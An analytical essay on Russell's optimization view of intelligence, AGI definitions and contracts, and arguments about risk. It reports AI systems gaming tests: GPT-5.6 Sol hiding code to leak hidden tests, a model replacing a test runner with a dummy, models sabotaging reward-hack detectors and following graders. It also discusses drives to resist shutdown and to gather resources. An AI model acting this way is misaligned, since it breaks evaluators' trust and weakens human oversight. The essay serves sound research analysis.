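Training a model to predict text is optimization, but nobody needs a theory of rational agents to think of it. The training text is also already written, so the model's predictions can't make it more predictable, as an agent that wanted a low score might try to do.

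The definition also gave little guidance about which methods would succeed, because an agent that maximizes expected utility can use either end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from raw data, or modular systems based on logic and probability. Russell expected in 2022 that AI would swing back towards modular systems over the following decade, though he acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. The decade isn't over, but the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks.

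### How much the standard model covers

One could object that language models do belong to the standard model, because people choose a loss function and a machine minimizes it. Russell uses the term broadly. His survey of ideas that arose "within the standard model" includes chip verification and Google's Knowledge Graph, a store of some five hundred billion facts that the company uses to answer searches. It is hard to say what objective a store of facts optimizes.

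If the standard model includes every method that minimizes a loss, it covers almost all of machine learning, but it also covers fitting a line to data by least squares, a method published in 1805. AI's definition of intelligence can't have caused a practice so much older than the field. The claim that this definition shaped what was built is more informative if the standard model covers only machines that choose actions to achieve a given objective. That includes chess programs and reinforcement learning, but not a language model trained only to predict text.

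Reinforcement learning has since brought language models closer to this narrower description, because it rewards a model based on what it writes and so favours whatever behaviour earns a high reward. From 2022 developers commonly used it to make models give answers that people rated highly. Since 2024 they have also used it to train models on problems with answers that a program can check. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems and the use of a required format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training, which is mostly prediction, as well as in reinforcement learning and alignment.

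Developers had a practical reason for the change, because checkable problems let a model improve beyond the examples that people had written. But they also needed methods that worked, and DeepSeek adapted its method from proximal policy optimization, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Those researchers belonged to a field that had for decades treated intelligent behaviour as reward maximization. This is better evidence for Russell's historical claim than the early history of AI, because the method links people who worked within the definition to systems that millions of people use. It doesn't show that nobody else would have invented the method.

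### Economically valuable work

The companies that build these systems now mostly define their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The labour market largely supplies the scoring function by setting a price on work, but somebody still has to decide how to measure "most".

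A hypothetical town has 60 carers who earn £20,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn £80,000. A machine that outperforms the engineers but not the carers can do the work of 40% of the town's workers, who earn 73% of its wages. It passes if "most" refers to wages and fails if it refers to workers. If competition from the machine then reduced engineers' pay to £20,000, their share of the wages would fall to 40%, and the same machine would fail by either measure. Work that nobody pays for, such as looking after one's own parents, doesn't count unless the tester assigns it a price.

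The charter includes a commitment that depends on this definition. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this would apply. If OpenAI keeps this promise, the definition could one day affect which company builds what.

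There is less sign that the definition guides OpenAI's choice of research. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning the economy. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no such formal claim.

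OpenAI did report results on work-like tasks. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. But *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the company left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high GDPval score wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the test consists of one-off tasks, not whole jobs that last for months.

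### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but the agreement excluded AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes to this arrangement:

- The 2019 announcement referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies", and the published definition was the one in OpenAI's charter.
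- An agreement from 2023, which the companies never published, reportedly said that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 whatever its technology achieved.

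The profit test measures how well a business does more than what its system can do. Suppose a system saves its customers $500 billion, but rivals offer something just as good and force the price down to what it costs to run. The system earns no profit and so doesn't count as AGI, though it might qualify if its owner had a monopoly.

Under the original terms, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology, so OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold for AGI and Microsoft from a high one. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it. A definition that sets the threshold at what investors are owed fits that description well.

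The contract did affect who could build what. According to Microsoft (2025), the October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI independently, which implies that the earlier terms had restricted this. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power that were well above what developers then used to train leading models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

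These terms restricted the scale and ownership of AI systems. They didn't specify whether a system should maximize reward, predict text or do something else. The April 2026 amendment, in which Microsoft describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", removed much of the definition's financial importance. Four months later, OpenAI launched Astra, which was trained with the same broad methods as before. Four months is too short to prove much, because work on Astra may well have begun before the amendment.

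The public documents show that the companies twice redesigned the arrangement for deciding when AGI had arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that these documents don't give the companies' reasons for changing the terms.

### Whether AGI should be the goal

Critics of AGI as a research goal assume that the choice of goal affects the research. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement, encourages bad science because nobody can test progress towards something so vague, and makes choices about values look purely technical. The paper argues that the term also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general system is supposedly for everything. It recommends more specific and more varied goals, and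 a larger role for people outside the field in choosing them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe a "goal lottery", in which a goal becomes popular because of incentives, circumstances or luck rather than its merits. This explains well how a vague goal can succeed, but it makes their remedy look weaker. If incentives made AGI the goal, those incentives would remain after researchers stopped using the word.

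Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful goal for AI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these requirements. They reject OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks. Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measures how quickly a system learns new tasks that matter. They expect specialized systems to do best because any machine has limited resources, and they argue that a protein-folding program shouldn't also have to do laundry.

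They hope their definition will direct research towards self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and towards models of how the world behaves (world models). But they also write that self-supervised learning "fueled the rise of GPTs", the kind of system whose dominance they want to end, and they concede that their definition doesn't require a particular architecture. One of them, Yann LeCun, had recommended world models in 2022, four years before the paper, so the preference for a method seems to have come before the definition. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, also asserts that naming a new goal changes what researchers build, though the methods he groups under it already existed.

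Pursuing general intelligence hasn't prevented specialized work. Google DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence, but the company also created AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialization.

### Money and benchmarks

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers sentence by sentence, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, all from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They identified 59 values used in the papers to justify or praise the work. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89% and efficiency in 84%. Only 15% connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

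The sample ends before ChatGPT, so these figures describe an earlier period. They also cover only what researchers wrote in successful papers, and those researchers may have had other reasons for their work. Still, the figures suggest that a researcher in those years could justify a project by improving a score, without appealing to any definition of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same influence today, and complain that shared tools and benchmarks give large language models momentum while narrowing the range of ideas researchers try.

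Over the same period, the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47%. Those companies could pay for the computers and data that modern systems need, which helps explain why methods that improve with scale did so well.

Investment alone is a poor guide to which methods will survive. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems. Russell says they had no evidence that the technology would solve their problems, but were afraid of being left behind. They quickly abandoned it when it disappointed them. At a dinner in 1993, people from Wall Street told him that AI had failed and no longer existed. University researchers still kept working on probability and reinforcement learning.

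Defining intelligence as optimization most plausibly mattered because a commitment to rational agents helped some researchers keep developing reinforcement learning when there was little money in it. Companies later adopted their methods because these raised scores on problems that a program could check. Benchmarks and money explain that later choice, and the scale of the systems, better than any definition does. Chollet's definition also had most of its influence through a benchmark, since later competitors were trying to solve the ARC puzzles.

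## Whether machines built to optimize a fixed objective are riskier

Russell's second claim, that optimizing machines are riskier, could be true even if he is wrong about why people built them. Engineers may have chosen optimization because the mathematics already existed and customers would pay.

The worry is much older than Russell's version. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered a machine that plays war games. If the rules for winning differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the country. He also recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home.

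### From a misstated objective to danger

Russell thinks catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent a goal of its own. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People who give a machine an objective in the real world usually leave out something they care about.
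2. The better a machine is at optimizing, the more it will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out.
3. For most objectives, a machine can do better if it has more resources and nobody can interfere with it.
4. The machine pursues the objective that people gave it.

If all four are true, a sufficiently capable machine will probably do serious harm and resist attempts to correct it.

When an objective leaves out something people value, a more capable optimizer can sacrifice more of it. In an invented example, a post office has 100 hours of staff time a day to divide between speed and care with fragile parcels. Its customers value the result at $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{c}$, where $s$ and $c$ are the hours spent on speed and care. An even split is best, at about 14.14. The manager asks a machine to maximize speed and forgets to mention care. A weak optimizer that gets only as far as 60 hours on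 speed and 40 on care lowers the value to 14.07, which hardly anyone would notice. A strong one spends all 100 hours on speed, and the value falls to 10.

A more capable machine can also make up for the neglect. If the strong machine finds another 100 hours a day by cutting waste and spends those on speed too, the value returns to 14.14. But if it gets the hours by taking staff from the hospital next door, the patients there lose care. Much of the danger depends on where a capable machine gets its resources.

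Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that machines with very different final goals will adopt some of the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has the same reason to stay switched on as Russell's coffee-fetching robot.

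Ordinary chess programs don't try to acquire resources or avoid being switched off, because they consider only the board and can only choose moves. The argument that most objectives encourage such behaviour applies to a machine that also models its own hardware and the people around it, can affect them, and has an objective that depends on results far enough ahead for the behaviour to help. A second computer next week is of little use to a machine whose objective covers only the next letter. Some objectives, such as "be switched off by noon", favour the opposite behaviour, so the claim about "most" objectives depends on how we weight them.

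Defining intelligence as optimization directly supports only the premise about sacrifice. If a more intelligent machine is by definition better at achieving its objective, it is also better at achieving a badly written one. How often people misstate objectives depends on the people and the tasks they hand over, and whether extra resources help depends on the machine's objective and abilities.

Whether a machine pursues the objective people wrote down depends on how they built it. A programmer can write an objective into a planning program, but someone who trains a neural network with rewards can't directly choose what it learns to pursue.

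### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In the short version they examine, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end the human species.

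Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about a machine escaping control, it means general intelligence, which is human abilities and more in every domain. In the premise that a machine can have any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. The conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use different meanings.

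Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help the argument. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too, and not every goal would survive that reflection. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be superb at Go and never consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved Go program and complain that people who warn of danger arbitrarily credit it with the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not with "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

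Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider whether some things matter more than winning. But greater intelligence also makes a machine better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the program, then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

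A paperclip maximizer also applies its current goal when it considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will usually keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

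I think Häggström's argument is stronger, and one of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports it. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier but still aims to win. A machine could likewise learn that off switches affect its games without gaining any reason to value something other than winning.

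Häggström admits that his argument would fail if three contested philosophical views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at around 10%. He also concedes that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

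Müller and Cannon don't deny that a capable instrumental machine could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, makes the more practical objection to the standard case that Bostrom's arguments show only that an intelligent machine *could* have goals hostile to people, but readers conclude that it probably would. To find out how likely such goals are, we need evidence about the machines people actually train.

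### Cheating on a test

There is good evidence that trained systems exploit gaps between the stated measure and what its designers meant. METR (2026), which evaluates leading AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

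METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

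| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR counts cheating as failure in its standard method, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

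These results support the premise that capable optimizers exploit badly stated objectives. The model did far better by the literal rule, "pass the tests", than by the rule METR intended. The results are weaker evidence that machines will seek resources or resist control, because a model can cheat on a programming task without any plan beyond that task. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

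*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July worked together for days to trick their test's scorer into accepting cheats.

### Recommendation algorithms

Russell's best-known everyday example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He argues that if its objective is clicks, it will learn to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict, which may push them towards extreme views. He is claiming both that clicks are a poor measure of what users want and that the software manipulates users to get more of them.

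The first claim has good support. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). The ranking algorithm showed people more angry and partisan posts, and they did not prefer the political posts it picked.

Studies have produced different results on whether feeds change people's politics. For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023) reports no significant change in their political polarization. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content appeared in people's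 feeds on X, formerly Twitter. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025) reports that ten days of this moved people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

The two experiments tested different changes, so both results could be right. Neither tested Russell's claim that an algorithm *learns* to make people predictable. Whether it could learn this depends on its training. An algorithm rewarded for a user's clicks over a whole year has an incentive to gradually change that person's tastes, while one rewarded only for the next click has no such incentive, though it might change them by accident.

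### Whether cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model began to misbehave in other ways after it learned to cheat on programming tests, which would make reward hacking more worrying. They first gave the model information about ways to cheat, mostly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks used to train Anthropic's commercial models.

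The model learned to cheat on the tasks. In separate tests it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

Each of three remedies worked: stopping the model from cheating, making its safety training more varied, or telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last remedy, the flawed reward stayed the same and the model still learned to cheat, yet the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The misstated objective therefore can't explain the wider misbehaviour by itself. The model's learned associations with cheating also seem to have mattered.

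Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* with two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They trained both on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable flaws, without telling them about the flaws. In one set of tasks, they varied the tests to prevent any single trick from working on all of them. GPT-OSS still found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

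After training, both models cheated more often in unfamiliar settings, including a chess match against a strong program. But they scored about zero on the six tests of wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had used, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling a model, partway through training, that reward hacking was "terrible and evil". The model cheated less for a short time and then went back to cheating, but its behaviour did not get worse in other ways.

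The models didn't seem to have acquired a general drive for reward either. In a maze task, the model could have found the file that determined the reward, but it usually didn't look for it. The few times it did look, it exploited the file. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that training taught the models a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

Yudelson and Ivanov offer several explanations for why their result differs from Anthropic's. One is that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat cheating as part of a malicious character, but Anthropic also saw wider misbehaviour when it used prompts instead of documents. A replication by Britain's AI Security Institute, which used such documents, found some wider misbehaviour, but not reliably across models or runs. Yudelson and Ivanov also admit that their training may have been too short or too weak. The evidence so far shows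 that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave in other ways, but doesn't always.

### Learning a different goal from the one in training

The argument from misstated objectives assumes that a machine pursues the objective people gave it. Hubinger and colleagues questioned this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a model for doing well on some measure, but that model may have a goal of its own, or none. Similarly, evolution favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who use contraception.

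Alex Turner applied a similar point to reinforcement learning in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). One of the simplest training methods shows what he had in mind. After a model takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$, the training program changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave the action, $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that would raise this probability fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A large reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward appears in the rule for changing the model, but the model need not observe or represent it. Training strengthens whatever led to the action, which may or may not be a desire for reward.

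A well-known experiment shows how this can go wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and that learned to run to the right. Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward every time in training, so the reward could not distinguish between them unless someone moved the coin.

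The designers of that game wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, so they had stated their objective correctly. Russell's diagnosis is therefore incomplete, since even a correctly stated objective can produce a machine that pursues something else. His remedy faces the same difficulty, because a machine trained to be uncertain about what people want and to defer to them may learn to defer only in situations that resemble its training.

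Models can also learn to pursue reward itself, or something close to it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how closely a model follows what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of writing loops in code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

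They measured how much more often the first copy used the compact style than the second. If the first used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the models' preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

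The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then couldn't finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. In another example, a late version had to produce a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers.

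Turner's argument is therefore best read as a warning against assuming that a trained model wants reward. It doesn't rule out that some models will. Højmark and colleagues' method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

Researchers at OpenAI examined o3's written reasoning during the same kind of training. The share of its responses to alignment tests in which it remarked that it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. In many of these tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same, but the researchers found no sign that it had taken on a malicious character.

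In one of these tests, which checks whether a model will falsify records to avoid a penalty, later safety training cut the rate of misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share of responses that mentioned grading or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model now behaves well for the right reasons, or still does so because of grading and oversight and has only stopped mentioning them.

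METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

All this weakens the link between the definition of intelligence and the danger, because what a machine ends up pursuing depends on details of its training that no definition specifies. But the danger remains, because Omohundro's reasoning about resources and off switches applies to any lasting goal, whether the machine's designers chose it or the machine picked it up by accident. None of these experiments compares a machine built to optimize a fixed objective with an equally capable one built to learn what people want, so they can't show which is riskier.

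### Machines without a pursued objective

Some researchers would avoid the problem by building machines that don't pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so answers would be probabilities. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit organization, LawZero, to develop the idea.

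Engineers would still train a Scientist AI to score well on the accuracy of its probabilities. They would have to make sure it doesn't learn to make its forecasts come true by acting on the world.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for machines that do act. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate is too high. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much. The guardrail therefore brings back a scoring function, but as a limit on what the agent may do instead of a goal to maximize.

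In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. Some would help develop new services. Together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, without any of them pursuing a broad, long-term goal. At a post office, one service might read addresses, another plan routes and a third test improvements to both. The address reader would have no reason to seek more computers, because its task is only to read the envelope in front of it.

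Separate services can still cause harm together, much as departments that each meet their own targets can ruin a company. People could also connect the services to a planner that has a broad goal. Drexler's model makes the danger less likely to arise from a single machine, but only as long as people keep the tasks separate.

The usual objection to both designs is that economic pressure will turn such systems into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system limited to advising has to wait for a person to act on its advice, so a competitor whose system acts for itself will be faster and cheaper. Branwen added that a system can become more intelligent by acting, because it can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to run.

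Suppose an adviser proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one. Checking them all takes almost 17 hours, so a company would need at least two people and would be tempted to skip the checks. A guardrail that passes 98% of the actions and refers only the doubtful ones to a person reduces the temptation, because the checking then takes 20 minutes. But the company then has an agent again, and its safety depends on how well the guardrail judges the 980 actions that nobody looks at.

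Developers moved quickly from training language models to predict text to training them to carry out long tasks, which suggests that the pressure is real. But economic pressure can also favour caution. Russell expects companies to support strict standards early on, because one firm's failure could damage the whole industry, and he points out that cell phone applications already have to meet software standards that a machine can check. He is less hopeful about enforcement. Someone could deliberately remove the safeguards from a well-designed system, and our poor record against malicious software makes him doubt that we would stop them.
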